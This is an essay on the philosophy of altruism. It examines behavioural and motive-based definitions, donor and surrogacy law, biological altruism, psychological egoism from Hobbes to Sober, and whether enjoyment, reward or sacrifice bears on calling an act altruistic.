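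Schefczyk and Peacock require that the agent have good reason to expect the act to succeed and to carry a cost, not that it actually do either. Someone who rescues a stranger from a fire and unexpectedly gets an enormous reward has still acted altruistically, even though she comes out ahead. A student who lends a friend a lucky mascot before an exam is not making a serious attempt to help, however sincerely he believes in it. A woman who buys a lottery ticket in order to win isn't an altruist, even if she knows that she will probably lose and that the proceeds go to charity.

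All these verdicts rely on everyday usage, which Schefczyk and Peacock acknowledge is not a precise guide. They compare economists to Humpty Dumpty, who claimed that a word meant whatever he chose, but they think intuitions about "altruism" are too unclear to settle every case. For example, they require that the agent expect to end up worse off overall, which excludes the man who gives away his theatre ticket, though many people would call him altruistic.

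### Donors and surrogates

Laws on organ donation and surrogacy have to classify helpers without determining their ultimate motives, and they rely mainly on outward facts, especially whether the helpers are paid. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 makes it an offence to reward someone for supplying an organ for transplant, although donors can recover their expenses and lost earnings. The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 prohibits "valuable consideration" for an organ but similarly allows payments for travel, housing and lost wages.

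British regulators use the phrase "altruistic donor" for a living person who gives an organ to a stranger. The donation is usually "non-directed", meaning that the transplant service chooses the recipient. A woman who gives her sister a kidney isn't an altruistic donor under this usage, even though she is also unpaid and may care more about the recipient than a stranger would. One reason for treating the cases differently is that she benefits from her sister's survival in a way that a stranger would not.

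In surrogacy law, an altruistic surrogate is a woman who carries a child for someone else without payment beyond her expenses. In Britain, the intended parents need a court order to become the child's legal parents, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 requires the court to check that nobody has paid more than reasonable expenses, unless the court authorises the payment. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 prohibits paying a surrogate but allows reimbursement. In this usage, a woman who does it unpaid to win her family's admiration is an altruistic surrogate, but a woman who accepts a fee is not, even if she would have done it for nothing.

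Transplant programmes look into donors' motives mostly to exclude bad ones. In Britain, an independent assessor interviews a living donor to check for pressure or reward. The US transplant network requires a psychosocial evaluation that covers the donor's reasons for giving, to make sure the decision is free of inducement and coercion. A donor who mainly wants to feel useful could pass both. Showing that a donor acts out of concern for the recipient would take much more evidence, and psychologists have tried to show this in people who give a kidney to a stranger.

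Kidney exchanges show how little we can sometimes learn about a person's motive from the outward facts. A man whose kidney isn't compatible with his wife may give it to a stranger, whose partner then gives a kidney to the man's wife. In 2007 the US Congress passed a law to make clear that such exchanges don't count as payment. The man gave a kidney to a stranger and received no money, but he did it for his wife.

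Some campaigners want to reward people who give a kidney to a stranger. The End Kidney Deaths Act, a bill introduced in the US House in 2024, proposed giving them a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. On the behavioural definition, these donors would be altruists only if the $50,000 didn't make up for the operation, the recovery and the risk. If it did, even someone who had decided to donate before hearing of the credit would no longer count as an altruist, which can't be right.

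Schefczyk and Peacock apply a more discriminating test to a blood donor who wants to help but also wants the free screening. If the wish to help would have been enough on its own, the donation is altruistic. If neither reason would have been enough alone, it is still altruistic, but less so the more she needs the screening to persuade her. If only the screening moves her, it isn't altruism. Applied to kidneys, the test separates a person who needed some help with the costs from one who was selling. But Schefczyk and Peacock still require the donor to expect a net loss, so they have the same difficulty with a willing donor whom the credit more than repays.

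A patient waiting for a kidney has no reason to care whether donors are called altruists. If the credit produced more kidneys, and donors weren't harmed or exploited, the patients' interests would count in its favour either way.

### Telling a gift from a theft

The checks for coercion point to another problem for the act account. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger benefits someone else at a cost to himself and can't expect any return, so he is an altruist under the behavioural definition as it stands.

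In *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?* (2024), Halperin and Levy find the same difficulty in biology. When one animal gains fitness and another loses it, the interaction may be altruism, predation or parasitism. Biologists distinguish them by asking which animal is the actor. They call the interaction altruism if the actor loses fitness and selfishness if the actor gains it. Halperin and Levy argue that the choice of actor depends on a disguised idea of intention.

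Helpful effects alone aren't enough to make an act altruistic, because a deer that falls into a pit feeds the wolf that finds it. Effects that occur regularly aren't enough either, since predators eat most sea turtle hatchlings before they reach the water, and nobody considers the hatchlings altruistic. The philosopher J. Wilson proposed that the behaviour must have the goal of benefiting another organism, meaning roughly that the animal adjusts what it does to reach that result. This excludes the deer but includes a warbler feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest. Wilson accepted the warbler as a case of altruism because it mistakes the chick for its own.

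Halperin and Levy's best counterexample involves no such mistake. The katydid, a kind of cricket, can't swim and normally avoids ponds. But a katydid infected with a parasitic hairworm jumps into the water and drowns, and the worm comes out to breed. If the katydid's jump has a goal, that goal is to help the worm.

Another proposal, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, is that selection must have maintained the behaviour because it benefits others and despite the harm to the actor. Halperin and Levy think that the katydid fits this too, because hosts often lack defences that would do them more harm than good. This is probably their weakest step. Selection on the host's side preserves the vulnerability for that reason, not because it helps the worm. But they can answer that selection on the worm's side does preserve the jump because it helps worms, and that one has to know who the actor is before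 deciding which side to look at.

Their argument matters most for worker ants, the standard example of biological altruism. In some species, chemicals released by the queen or other workers keep workers sterile. In others, workers lay eggs, but their nestmates destroy the eggs. It isn't obvious that these workers are giving up reproduction. One could equally say that the queen is exploiting them.

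A natural reply is that the worker's sterility helps pass on her genes through her relatives, while drowning does nothing for the katydid's genes. Biologists express this with **inclusive fitness**, which adds an organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness, to its own offspring. Halperin and Levy object that one has to know which organism caused an effect before adding it to any organism's total. They imagine two populations with the same statistics, in which animals with a certain gene have fewer offspring while their partners have more. In one, these animals share their food. In the other, all the animals steal, and those with the gene are good at stealing but bad at guarding their food.

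Halperin and Levy see three options. Biologists might find a better test of who the actor is, stop using the category of altruism, or treat it as a useful way of describing some interactions. They are pessimistic about finding a better test.

With human beings it is usually clear who is acting, because people make decisions. The mugging victim would keep his wallet if he could, while a volunteer is free to stay at home. Supporters of the act account can therefore require that help be voluntary and still ignore the reason for it. This makes the account more plausible, but it no longer depends only on what an observer can see.

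### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes are only about words. A biologist who calls the bee an altruist and a neighbour who says that bees can't be altruists may agree about everything the bee does and feels. Neither the biological nor the psychological sense of the word implies the other. As Doris, Stich and colleagues note, parents who want their child to do well for the child's own sake have an altruistic motive, but they are usually increasing their own fitness. Ramsey argues that biological, psychological and helping altruism have no common essence but all fit in a single "altruism space".

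Other disputes look verbal but are substantive. Some biologists apply "weak altruism" to an act that gives the agent ten extra offspring and each of its neighbours twenty, because the agent gains less than they do. Okasha points out that there is a real issue about whether such behaviour evolves in the same way as behaviour that leaves the agent with fewer offspring. Many biologists think it doesn't, because it can spread even if organisms pair up at random.

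Using one word for several things can also lead to false conclusions. Clavien and Chapuisat criticise a 2005 book by the economist Herbert Gintis and colleagues for treating experimental evidence of unselfish motives as a reason to doubt biologists' explanations of altruism. Evidence that people want to help strangers doesn't show that helping lowers the helper's fitness, so it can't refute an explanation of behaviour that lowers fitness.

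Two people might agree about what the businessman gave, what it cost him and why he gave it, and disagree only about whether to call it altruism. If one of them also thinks he deserves the credit people give to those who care about the sick, they disagree about more than the word. Clavien and Chapuisat consider behavioural altruism a poor indicator of morality, because most moral views give some weight to a person's intentions. Someone can call the businessman's gift altruistic in the economist's sense and still think he deserves less admiration than an anonymous donor who cared about the patients.

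## The view that every motive is self-interested in the end

The businessman paid for a hospital wing to win a good name. Someone else might have paid for it anonymously, out of concern for the patients. A psychological egoist thinks the two donors would differ only in what they hoped to get for themselves. The anonymous donor perhaps wanted to feel like a good person, or to stop feeling upset whenever he drove past the old hospital.

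**Psychological egoism** is the claim that every ultimate desire is a desire for one's own good. Egoists accept that people help each other and often want each other to be happy, but they think people want this only as a means to some good of their own. Someone can believe this without approving of selfishness, because it is a claim about what people are like. Joel Feinberg, in *Psychological Egoism*, an essay he first wrote in 1958, notes that egoists usually think people are incapable of wanting anything else for its own sake. The most common version is **psychological hedonism**, which says that people's only ultimate desires are to feel pleasure and avoid pain.

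According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are arguably the only major philosophers to have explicitly endorsed egoism, though psychologists and economists have often assumed it.

### Hobbes's sixpence and Lincoln's pigs

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes claims that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. Because giving is voluntary, he reasons, nobody gives without intending some good to himself. If givers expected to be disappointed, nobody would begin to trust or help anyone, so Hobbes makes gratitude a law of nature. It requires anyone who receives a gift to try to make sure that the giver has no good reason to regret it.

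In *A Brief Life of Thomas Hobbes, 1588-1679*, John Aubrey recalls walking into the Strand in London with his friend Hobbes when a poor and infirm old man begged from them. Hobbes looked at the man with pity and gave him sixpence. A clergyman named Jasper Mayne asked Hobbes whether he would have done it if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because he was "in pain to consider the miserable condition of the old man", and the gift that relieved the old man also relieved Hobbes.

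Feinberg quotes a similar story about Abraham Lincoln from an Illinois newspaper, though he suspects somebody made it up. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that selfishness prompts all good deeds. Just then they passed a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were drowning in a muddy slough. Lincoln stopped the coach, ran back and lifted them out. When his companion asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln called the rescue "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow to suffer.

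In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, Hume distinguishes the view that every motive is self-interested in the end from the cruder view that all benevolence is hypocrisy. A follower of Hobbes can admit that friendship is sincere and still argue that it is an unusual form of self-love. Hume rejects this too, but he doesn't think it would matter much to morality if it were true. Some people's self-love would still lead them to care about others while other people's would not, and we would still have reason to prefer the first kind of person. He adds that Hobbes himself lived an irreproachable life.

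Most helpers don't explain themselves as Lincoln did, but egoists reply that people often hide their motives from themselves. A man may believe he is giving out of duty when he really wants to be admired, or to be able to congratulate himself. Since people are so often wrong about their motives, perhaps they are wrong whenever they think they have acted unselfishly.

### Three strengths of the claim

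Someone who says that true altruism does not exist could mean any of three things that Kraut describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The example of the volunteer who teaches reading on Tuesdays shows how they differ.

The boldest version of this view is that nobody ever cares about another person's good for its own sake. A volunteer who teaches reading would then ultimately want something like a pleasant evening, and her pupils' progress would matter to her only because it helps make the evening pleasant. A more modest version is that altruism is never pure. She may want her pupils to read for their own sake, but she always has some self-interested motive as well. A third version is only that nobody knowingly makes a sacrifice for others. She might sometimes teach purely for her pupils' sake, but she would stay at home if she believed that going would leave her even slightly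 worse off. If this last claim is true, there is no **strong altruism**, which means helping another person while believing that one loses some well-being by it.

The boldest claim implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. Only the boldest conflicts with the view that some acts are altruistic because of their motives, since a person who acts partly for someone else's sake, or does so only when it requires no sacrifice, still has an altruistic motive. People who say that nobody is truly altruistic, because everybody gets something out of helping, may have the second claim in mind but think they have established the first.

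Kraut thinks the claim that altruism is never pure is the hardest to refute. Nobody is aware of all their own motives, so some self-interest may always be present, though this doesn't show that it is. He finds the claim that people never make sacrifices for others much less plausible, because it requires everyone to be alike. It seems more likely that some people are never altruistic, some are altruistic only when they lose nothing by it, and others make sacrifices, a few of them very large ones.

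### Every motive is one's own

One argument that every motive is ultimately self-interested requires no evidence about people. Suppose Pam ran into a burning building because she wanted Jim to live. Since that desire was her own, the argument goes, she was pursuing her own ends, and people who always pursue their own ends are selfish.

Joseph Butler answered this view in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He agrees that a person's love of her neighbour is her own, as is the pleasure she gets from it. But if that made it self-love, no creature could act from anything else. People don't use "self-love" that way, and if they did, they would need new words to distinguish someone who coolly works out what is to his advantage from someone who ruins himself for a friend.

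Feinberg replies, as Moran does about Omar, that whose desire it is doesn't settle what the desire is for. He adds that the egoist's premise is true by definition, so no fact about people's motives can follow from it.

In *Philosophical Egoism*, Schmid (2010) doubts even that people always act on their own desires. He argues that someone who moves along a park bench to make room may be motivated by the other person's wish to sit down, without any desire of her own to help. This is controversial, since many philosophers think that acting on one's own desire is part of what it means to act. Feinberg's reply to the egoist holds whether or not Schmid is right.

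### The pleasure of getting what one wants

A second argument is that people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, so perhaps the pleasure is what they wanted all along.

Feinberg replies that something can accompany every successful action without being its aim. He uses an example from the psychologist William James, in which a steamship burns coal all the way across the Atlantic but doesn't cross in order to burn coal. MIT's *Problems of Philosophy*, a set of lecture notes from 2010, gives a simpler comparison. Someone is always a little older by the time she gets what she wants, but that doesn't mean she wanted to get older.

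Satisfying a desire doesn't always bring pleasure. People sometimes get what they have wanted for years and are disappointed. Someone who wants a dreamless sleep can't have pleasant sensations during it.

An egoist might reply that people who get what they want are always satisfied in some sense. But "satisfaction" can mean either a feeling of contentment or only that what a person wanted has happened. If Pam had carried Jim out and then died of her burns before learning that he would live, her desire would have been satisfied in the second sense, but she would have felt no contentment from it. The egoist's claim is true by definition in the second sense, so it doesn't show anything about our motives.

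Butler goes further and argues that pleasure couldn't be the only thing people want. People enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because they have an appetite only for food. He concludes that pleasure depends on already wanting something other than pleasure. Hume extends the point to mental pleasures. A man without vanity takes no delight in praise, and someone who isn't angry gets no pleasure from punishing an enemy. On Hume's account, even the businessman must want admiration before he can enjoy it. That is a difficulty for hedonism but not for every kind of egoism, since one might count admiration as part of his own good.

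Feinberg uses the same reasoning against Lincoln. He asks why saving the pigs would have given Lincoln any peace of mind if that was all Lincoln cared about. Feinberg thinks Lincoln must already have wanted the pigs to be safe for their own sake.

He also argues that hedonism fails once one asks what "pleasure" means. If it means satisfaction, the hedonist is saying that people want only the satisfaction of their desires, and that those desires are themselves only for satisfaction. This explanation never identifies anything a person could pursue. A group of perfect altruists would have the same problem if each wanted only that the others get what they wanted.

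If pleasure means an agreeable sensation, like that of a hot bath, the theory at least makes a definite claim, but Feinberg thinks it is plainly false. He mentions Christian martyrs who faced the lions and Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves alight and threw themselves at German tanks. A martyr might have hoped for pleasure in heaven, so the soldiers are the better example. But hedonists also say people act to avoid pain, and a hedonist could insist that such a soldier found the thought of holding back unbearable.

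### Desire as a kind of hunger

Kraut builds a third argument from ideas in Plato's dialogues. Suppose that a desire lies behind every action, and that all desires are like hunger. A hungry person wants food only for the feeling of having eaten. On this model, if I give you a present because I think you will like it, I want you to be pleased only for the satisfaction I will feel when you are.

Kraut accepts that hunger is a desire to be in a certain state oneself, since someone who still feels hungry after a meal hasn't got what he wanted. Butler and Hume think instead that hunger is a desire for food, and that the pleasure of eating comes afterwards. Even if Kraut is right about hunger, the egoist's argument fails because other desires aren't like it.

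His example is a father who wants his young children to prosper as adults, long after his death, and sets aside money for them, some of which he needs himself. He won't be there to enjoy their success, and because he can't be sure the money will help, he doesn't get much satisfaction from setting it aside now. He wants his children to prosper, and he can't tell from any feeling of his own whether they have.

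An egoist can still say that the father is acting to relieve his own worry, and "not much satisfaction" isn't the same as none. But that is a guess about one man, and the argument from hunger was meant to show that everybody's motives must be self-interested. Once we admit that people can desire something they will never experience, we can't tell whether the father's desire is of that kind just by thinking about the nature of desire.

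Kraut also questions whether a desire lies behind every action. People often say they don't want to do something but think they ought to. Someone might stop to help a confused stranger because she sees that he needs help, although she would rather go home. One can call her belief that she ought to help a "desire", but then the word covers whatever moves people to act, and it is no longer plausible that every desire is like hunger.

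### Sober's objection to Butler

Sober (1992) argues that Butler did not refute hedonism, although many philosophers long thought he had. Butler's premises are about what people want and don't address why they want it, which is what hedonism is about.

Butler can show, at most, that someone who enjoys a meal must have wanted food:

desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of this and add one more step at the beginning:

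ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler is right that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, but that desire is still instrumental. Lincoln may likewise have wanted the pigs to be safe for the sake of his own peace of mind, even if their safety gave him peace of mind only because he wanted it.

Butler also overstates his case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sugar seems to taste pleasant whatever a person wanted beforehand, and wanting to be rid of a headache needn't depend on wanting anything else. The MIT notes make a similar point about Lincoln, who might have found the sow's distress uncomfortable in the way that a car alarm bothers people who don't care about the car. He could then have got relief from saving the pigs without caring about them, so Feinberg is wrong to think Lincoln's explanation makes no sense.

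Butler's conclusion would follow from a stronger premise, that whenever people benefit from helping, they benefit because they ultimately wanted something other than their own benefit. But no egoist would accept that premise. The premise also wrongly implies that nobody ever helps just to get something out of it, since the businessman did.

Feinberg has another argument, the paradox of hedonism. He imagines a man, Jones, who has no interest in nature, art, sport, knowledge or other people, and wants only to be happy. Jones is bound to be miserable, because people become happy by caring about other things. Since some people are happy, Feinberg infers that they must have strong desires for things other than happiness. They probably do, but Sober's objection applies here too. A lonely man might take up gardening because he hopes it will make him happy, and then become absorbed in his roses.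 His strong interest in them would make him happy, but he might still give them up if they stopped making him happy.

Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, accepts that Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism but thinks it blocks a common inference to it. Many people notice that getting what they want is pleasant and conclude that they want only pleasure. Butler offers another explanation, that the pleasure comes from getting something they already wanted. The fact that it is pleasant therefore doesn't support hedonism in particular.

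The MIT notes suggest a way of telling the two explanations apart. Suppose Lincoln could have taken a pill that stopped him worrying about the pigs, and this would have been easier than wading into the mud. If he would have taken it and driven on, he wanted only to feel better. If he would have saved the pigs anyway, feeling better wasn't all he wanted. According to the notes, it is hard to believe that Lincoln would have taken the pill, given what he was like.

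This test isn't conclusive, because he might have refused the pill out of shame at the idea of drugging himself while the pigs drowned. To rule that out, we would have to imagine a pill that removed the shame as well. But the test addresses a question that has an answer, and the psychologist C. Daniel Batson has run experiments on the same principle, in which people can escape from another person's suffering without helping.

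### When egoism says nothing

An egoist might say that Lincoln would have refused the pill because he would have enjoyed refusing it, and that if he hadn't enjoyed it, he would have been avoiding some deeper discomfort. It is then hard to see what could count against the theory. *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"* (2013) summarises Feinberg's objection that a person understands a claim about the facts only if he knows what would be evidence against it. If egoists wouldn't call any conceivable act unselfish, they have probably redefined "selfish" to mean "motivated", which reduces their theory to the claim that all motivated acts are motivated.

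People can use words however they like, as Butler also says, but even if we call every act "selfish", we would still need separate names for acts that aim at someone else's good and acts that aim at one's own.

Fieser (2001), in *Egoism vs. Altruism*, attributes a similar charge against Hobbes to Bernard Gert, that Hobbes's egoism is merely true by definition. Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that a person calls "good" whatever he desires. If "some good to himself" means only something he desires, then every voluntary act aims at it, and Hobbes's giving the sixpence shows only that he wanted to give it. But Hobbes also uses the principle to argue that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who is trying to kill him, because he couldn't be aiming at any good to himself in doing so. That argument needs "good" to mean something like his own survival or advantage, since a person might desire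 to die for a cause. So Hobbes sometimes relies on a version of the principle that is true by definition and sometimes on one that could be false.

The charge that egoism can't be tested isn't fair to every egoist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory, properly stated, rules out any ultimate desire that isn't for one's own good. Such a desire may be hard to detect, but so are many things that scientists look for. If this difficulty counted against egoism, it would also count against the opposite view, that some ultimate desires are for the good of others. Even if nobody could test egoism, it might still be true.

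A version of egoism that could be false needs evidence. Its defenders have traditionally offered three kinds, and none of them is strong.

The first argument is that people often deceive themselves about their motives, so they may always be doing so. Feinberg admits that this argument contains no logical mistake, but moving from "often" to "always" takes far more evidence than anyone has collected. Hume adds that people hide a motive from themselves when it is mixed with others they would rather have. A man who has lost both a friend and a patron may tell himself that all his grief is for the friend. It doesn't follow that a man who never needed a patron is secretly grieving for some subtle interest.

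If people can be wrong about their own motives, they can be wrong about selfish ones too. Lincoln's statement that he acted for peace of mind could be mistaken, as could Hobbes's account of his own motives, and either man may have been kinder than he thought. Kraut imagines someone who holds that nobody ever acts purely for their own sake, because some hidden concern for others is always present. That claim is about as hard to refute as the claim that altruism is never pure.

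Parents teach children to be considerate by rewarding and punishing them, which might suggest that people are kind only to gain rewards or avoid punishment. But moral training can itself produce altruists, as Stich argues. Some 14-month-olds also help others spontaneously, according to a study that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, and they are unlikely to have learned by then that helping benefits them, although the study doesn't show what the children wanted.

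Finally, explaining everything by one kind of motive is simpler than explaining it by several. Hume blames this "love of simplicity" for much false reasoning in philosophy. He allows that surprising explanations often turn out to be right in physics, but thinks the obvious explanation of a feeling is usually the true one. His example is a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. He says that explaining her devotion by an intricate calculation of self-interest is like supposing that the tiny wheels of a watch move a loaded wagon.

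Hume is right that egoists need to give us a reason to believe something so contrary to appearances. But hedonists can explain why a mother stayed at her sick child's bedside without supposing that she calculated anything. They can say that she couldn't bear to see her child suffer, which is a simple and plausible motive. We can't tell by common sense whether she wanted her own distress to end or her child to live, because she would have stayed in either case.

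### Revenge and duty

Egoism can be false without altruism being real, because some ultimate desires might be for nobody's good.

Revenge is the example Butler and Hume use most. An angry man may ruin himself to destroy an enemy, and Feinberg thinks that people have sacrificed themselves to harm others about as often as to help them. Hume asks why a philosopher who grants that people can want vengeance regardless of their own interest should refuse to say the same of friendship. This is a good question for anyone who grants the point about vengeance, but a consistent hedonist will deny it and say that the angry man wants relief from his anger.

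The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a madman wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral. He doesn't expect to enjoy it, and he might even arrange for it in his will. If he wants the party for its own sake, psychological egoism is false, but he isn't an altruist either.

Duty matters more in ordinary life. Emma acted from duty if she took her sick neighbour the casserole only to obey the norm, and Jasper Mayne asked Hobbes about the same motive in the Strand. If Hobbes had given the old man sixpence only because Christ commanded it, with no thought of heaven or hell, his motive would have been neither self-interested nor altruistic, and so a counterexample to his own theory.

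## Whether enjoyment or gain disqualifies a good deed

Hobbes said giving sixpence to the old man in the Strand relieved him as well as the old man. Many people who reject his view of human nature still think a benefit like this counts against calling the giver an altruist. They may accept that the woman who teaches two adults to read cares about her pupils, yet hesitate to call her an altruist because she enjoys it so much. They may feel the same about a donor whose name goes on a building, or a doctor who collects a fee. Whether they are right depends on what part the benefit plays in the decision to help.

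### Four roles for a benefit

Suppose the volunteer signs up to teach because she has heard that some adults in her town can't read a bus timetable. She expects the evenings to be dull, but she loves them. Her pleasure can't have been her reason for signing up, because she didn't expect it.

By November she knows she will enjoy herself and looks forward to Tuesdays, but she still goes because her pupils need to learn. Her pleasure has become a foreseen side effect, just as wearing down her shoes is for a woman who walks to Main Street for an espresso.

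A different volunteer might want her pupils to read and also want some company after a week spent mostly alone. Another might volunteer only for the pleasure of company. She would have joined a choir if there had been one nearby, and she cares about her pupils' progress only because cheerful pupils are more fun.

An observer would see the same lessons in every case. On the motive account, the volunteer is an altruist in both September and November. The woman who also wants company has mixed motives, one of them altruistic. Pleasure by itself never disqualifies anyone on this view. The woman who wants only company isn't an altruist because she has no concern for her pupils, and she still wouldn't be one if the evenings turned out to be miserable.

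Between September and November, the volunteer learned that she liked teaching, but her reason for doing it didn't change. If that were enough to disqualify her, she could remain an altruist only by forgetting each week that she had enjoyed the last one. People who think that foreseeing the pleasure spoils the deed have to explain why learning that she enjoys teaching makes it no longer altruistic.

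The act account has trouble here if it requires the helper to end up worse off. If all these women enjoy their evenings equally, and the enjoyment compensates for what they gave up to go, none of them is an altruist, not even the one who expected to be bored. A defender could count only the pleasure that the helper expected, but then that volunteer is an altruist in September and stops being one by November, once she expects to enjoy herself. Economists avoid the problem by not counting the pleasure of giving against what the helper gives up, and then all the women count as altruists, including the one who would rather have been in a choir.

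### Aristotle's generous person and Kant's friend of mankind

Aristotle thought that enjoyment was part of being generous. In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a generous person as someone who gives the right amount to the right people because it is a fine thing to do, and who does so with pleasure, or at least without pain. Someone who finds it painful to give isn't generous, because he would rather have the money than do the fine act. On this view, what people enjoy shows what they value. If one man gives a neighbour fifty pounds gladly and another gives the same amount with a wince, the second probably cares more about the money.

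Seneca includes the giver's pleasure in his definition of a benefit, which he calls the act of a well-wisher who "bestows joy and derives joy from the bestowal of it".

Aristotle's generous person gives because giving is fine, which is not quite the same as giving for the recipient's sake. He comes closer to the modern idea of altruism when he says that we should wish a friend good things for the friend's own sake. But his point about pleasure applies to altruists too, because people are usually glad when something they want happens. If one of the pupils managed for the first time to read a letter from his daughter aloud and his teacher felt nothing, we might wonder whether the teacher had wanted him to learn at all.

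Immanuel Kant seems to take the opposite view. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man so sympathetic that he delights in spreading joy, without any vanity or self-interest. Kant finds this amiable and thinks it deserves praise and encouragement, but he denies that it has any true moral worth. He then imagines the same man so sunk in his own grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. If the man still helps, simply because it is his duty, Kant thinks his act has genuine moral worth for the first time.

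Kant's complaint about sympathy is that it leads people to do the right thing only by luck. He compares it to the love of honour, which sometimes makes people do their duty and sometimes doesn't. The philosopher Barbara Herman gave an example in 1981. Someone sees a man struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and feels an immediate wish to help him. Sympathy alone won't lead her to ask whether he is a thief. Kant had nothing against the feeling itself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says we ought to cultivate sympathy and shouldn't avoid sickrooms or places where we will find the poor. Readers nonetheless often take him to mean that enjoying a good deed spoils it. The poet Friedrich Schiller made fun of that idea in verses about a man who likes helping his friends and therefore worries that he isn't virtuous.

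Kant is asking what gives an act moral worth, not whether it is altruistic. His friend of mankind is an altruist on the motive account, because other people's troubles move him to help, he has no ulterior motive, and his delight is a side effect. When he later helps from duty alone, his act gains moral worth, but it is less clearly altruistic. If only the thought that he must help moves him, he is like Emma when she takes her neighbour a casserole only to obey the norm. He may be closer to altruism than she is, because Kant thinks the duty to help others is a duty to make their ends one's own. Somebody who does that aims at their good, even if he feels nothing for them.

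One can therefore agree with Kant about moral worth and still call the happy volunteer an altruist. Aristotle would probably admire the grieving man's self-control but think he would be better off, and a better person, once his warmth returned. Kant and Aristotle disagree about what the best person is like, but neither gives a reason to think that enjoying an act makes it less altruistic.

### Seneca on a giver who also profits

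Money and power may seem more suspicious motives than enjoyment. In Book VI of *On Benefits*, Seneca says that whether we owe anything to a man who helped us for his own sake depends on whether he also acted for ours. He compares someone who looks only to his own interest to a farmer who feeds his flock through the winter, or a slave dealer who fattens his captives to sell them for more. He quotes Cleanthes's remark that there is a great difference between doing a favour and doing business.

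If the giver was thinking of both himself and the recipient, Seneca is happy for him to profit too, and would even like him to get the larger share. He thinks it extremely mean to say that nothing counts as a benefit unless it causes the giver some hardship. He is stricter in Book I, where he says that a man who gives with any thought of repayment deserves to be cheated. The two passages are compatible if he objects in Book I to treating a gift as a loan, and not to every kind of gain.

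Seneca then imagines a man who can win public office only by ransoming ten citizens from among a large number of captives. The man admits to Seneca, one of the captives, that he will do it purely for his own sake, and asks whether Seneca will owe him nothing. Seneca replies that he will owe him something. Ambition explains why the man ransoms ten people, but any ten would have done, so in choosing Seneca he did something for Seneca's sake. If there had been only ten captives, none of them would owe him anything. If he had drawn lots, Seneca would owe him a little for including him in the draw.

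Seneca is too hasty here, since the candidate might have picked the ten captives nearest the door, but his method is good. We can find out whether a person who gains by helping also cares about the people he helps by looking at the choices that the gain doesn't explain. The town might have thought just as well of the businessman if he had paid for a concert hall. If he chose a hospital wing because he wanted sick people to recover, concern for them explains part of what he did, even though he would have given nothing anonymously. Concern doesn't explain his choice if he made it because his publicist said hospitals get better coverage.

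Seneca applies the same reasoning to people who work for pay. A man who buys grain may need it to stay alive, but he owes the merchant only the price, because the merchant was thinking of his profit. A doctor who takes your pulse and moves on to the next patient has earned only his fee. But if he sits by your bed among your anxious friends and hurries back whenever you get worse, you owe him what you would owe a friend. Modern laws on surrogacy and organ donation treat payment as decisive, which makes them easier to apply. Seneca's approach recognizes that a nurse can need her wages and also care about her patients.

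### Would you have done it without the reward?

A simpler way to find out whether a reward mattered is to ask whether the person would have helped without it. Schefczyk and Peacock use this question to judge the blood donor who also wants free screening. Asking whether Lincoln would still have helped the pigs if a pill could have stopped him worrying about them applies the same test. The test works well when the reward is easy to separate from the help, like a fee or a plaque, but it can mislead in other cases.

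Asking whether someone would have helped without a particular motive doesn't always show whether that motive played a part. A volunteer might be willing to teach for her pupils' sake alone, and also for the company alone. She would then have taught without the company, and she would have taught without caring about her pupils. If this meant that neither motive played a part, nothing would have moved her to teach, which is absurd. Similarly, a shelf on two brackets may stay up when either one is removed, but that doesn't mean that neither is holding it up.

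Kant scholars face the same problem when someone acts from both duty and sympathy. Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that such an act can have moral worth as long as the sense of duty would have been enough by itself. Herman objected that it might have been enough only because the circumstances happened to be easy. She thought moral worth depends on which motive the person acts on, whatever else they feel. That motive is harder to discover than what they would have done from duty alone, but it does seem to be what we want to know.

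Asking whether someone would have helped without the enjoyment or gain is also unfair to people who need both motives. A tired volunteer might go out on a wet night because she wants her pupils to learn and expects to have some fun, when neither reason would have been enough alone. She wouldn't have gone without the prospect of fun, but that doesn't mean it was her only reason. Sometimes a reward only removes an obstacle. If she can't afford the bus and the library pays her fare, she needs the money to get there, but it isn't her reason for going.

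Other people pass the test without deserving to. A donor might give to a hospital purely for the publicity, without a thought for the patients. If the newspapers had shown no interest, he would have had time to think about the patients, felt sorry for them and given the same amount. He therefore passes the test, even though he gave only for the publicity.

Finally, we can't always take away the reward without changing something else. The volunteer is delighted when her pupil reads his daughter's letter aloud. To imagine her without that delight, we have to imagine either that he hasn't learned to read or that she no longer cares whether he has. She might well stop teaching in either case, but that wouldn't show that she had been teaching for the delight.

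### Whether altruism requires a sacrifice

Perhaps the real objection to the happy volunteer is that she gives nothing up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kraut calls altruism strong when the helper expects to lose some well-being. An act is altruistic in his weak sense if the helper does it at least partly because it benefits someone else or avoids harming them. Pure altruism need not be strong, as the man with the theatre ticket shows. A volunteer who wants company as well as progress for her pupils isn't a pure altruist, but she is a strong one if she thinks she would be better off spending Tuesdays with her grandchildren. People who talk about "true" altruism often seem to want both purity and sacrifice.

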